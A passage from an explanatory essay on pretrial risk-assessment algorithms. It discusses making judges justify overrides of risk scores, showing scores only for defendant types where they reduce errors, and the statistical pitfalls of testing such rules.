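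Courts can also require judges to give a reason for each override. This makes overriding more work and leaves a record that critics can use, so McLaughlin and Spiess's model implies that agreement should rise. Accuracy will rise only if the overrides that disappear were mostly wrong. Suppose the requirement eliminates a random half of the overrides by the two invented judges, who each overrode 20 recommendations out of 100. Judge B, whose overrides were usually wrong, improves from 62 correct decisions to 66. Judge A, whose overrides were usually right, falls from 74 to 72. In a court like the one in the mid-Atlantic city, where nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, the requirement would probably help on balance but make the best judges' decisions worse.

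Requiring judges to write down their reasons for overriding a risk score would work better if it discouraged bad reasons more than good ones. A judge who has to write "he has missed court before" may notice that the score already includes this, whereas "his employer came to the hearing" is new information. A court could test whether judges notice by requiring reasons in a random half of cases. It should count errors as well as overrides, because judges might override the score less often just to avoid the paperwork.

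### Showing the score only where it helps

Another approach is to change which cases come with a score, rather than how judges use it. Ben-Michael and colleagues use their trial method to work out a rule under which judges see the recommendation only for the types of defendant where it reduces judges' errors.

In a hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants, half are under 30. Showing judges the score prevents 12 errors among the older defendants and causes 12 among the younger ones. A trial of the tool would find no average effect on errors, and the court might drop it. If the court showed judges the score only for older defendants, they would make 12 fewer errors than without the tool.

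Chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose the score has no effect on anyone, and researchers divide a trial with 1,000 people in each arm into ten equal types of defendant. Researchers can't count errors directly because needless demands for cash are hidden, so they have to use the subtraction method, which is noisier. Its estimate for each type will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, given 100 people of each type per arm and the release and rearrest rates of the earlier invented trial. Around five of the ten types will seem to benefit, by an average of about 9 points. Those five types make up half of all cases, so a rule that showed the score only for them would appear to cut errors by 4 or 5 points across the court, even though it had no effect. Researchers can limit this problem by using few types and demanding strong evidence for each, but only a trial on new cases can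 show that such a rule works.

Outside court, Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that decides case by case whether advice is likely to help the person receiving it. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this selective advice than when they received advice in every case. The system could learn from cases with known answers, including those that people got wrong. A court doesn't know what defendants who stayed in jail would have done if released, so it would have to use a randomized trial to learn when to give advice, as Ben-Michael and colleagues propose.

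A rule for which cases get a risk score can also affect decisions in the cases without one. If a court shows scores only for defendants with long records, a judge who knows the rule could infer from a missing score that the record is short. Virginia's judges seem to have made a similar inference when they treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a warning. A trial of the rule therefore has to include cases without scores as well as those with them.
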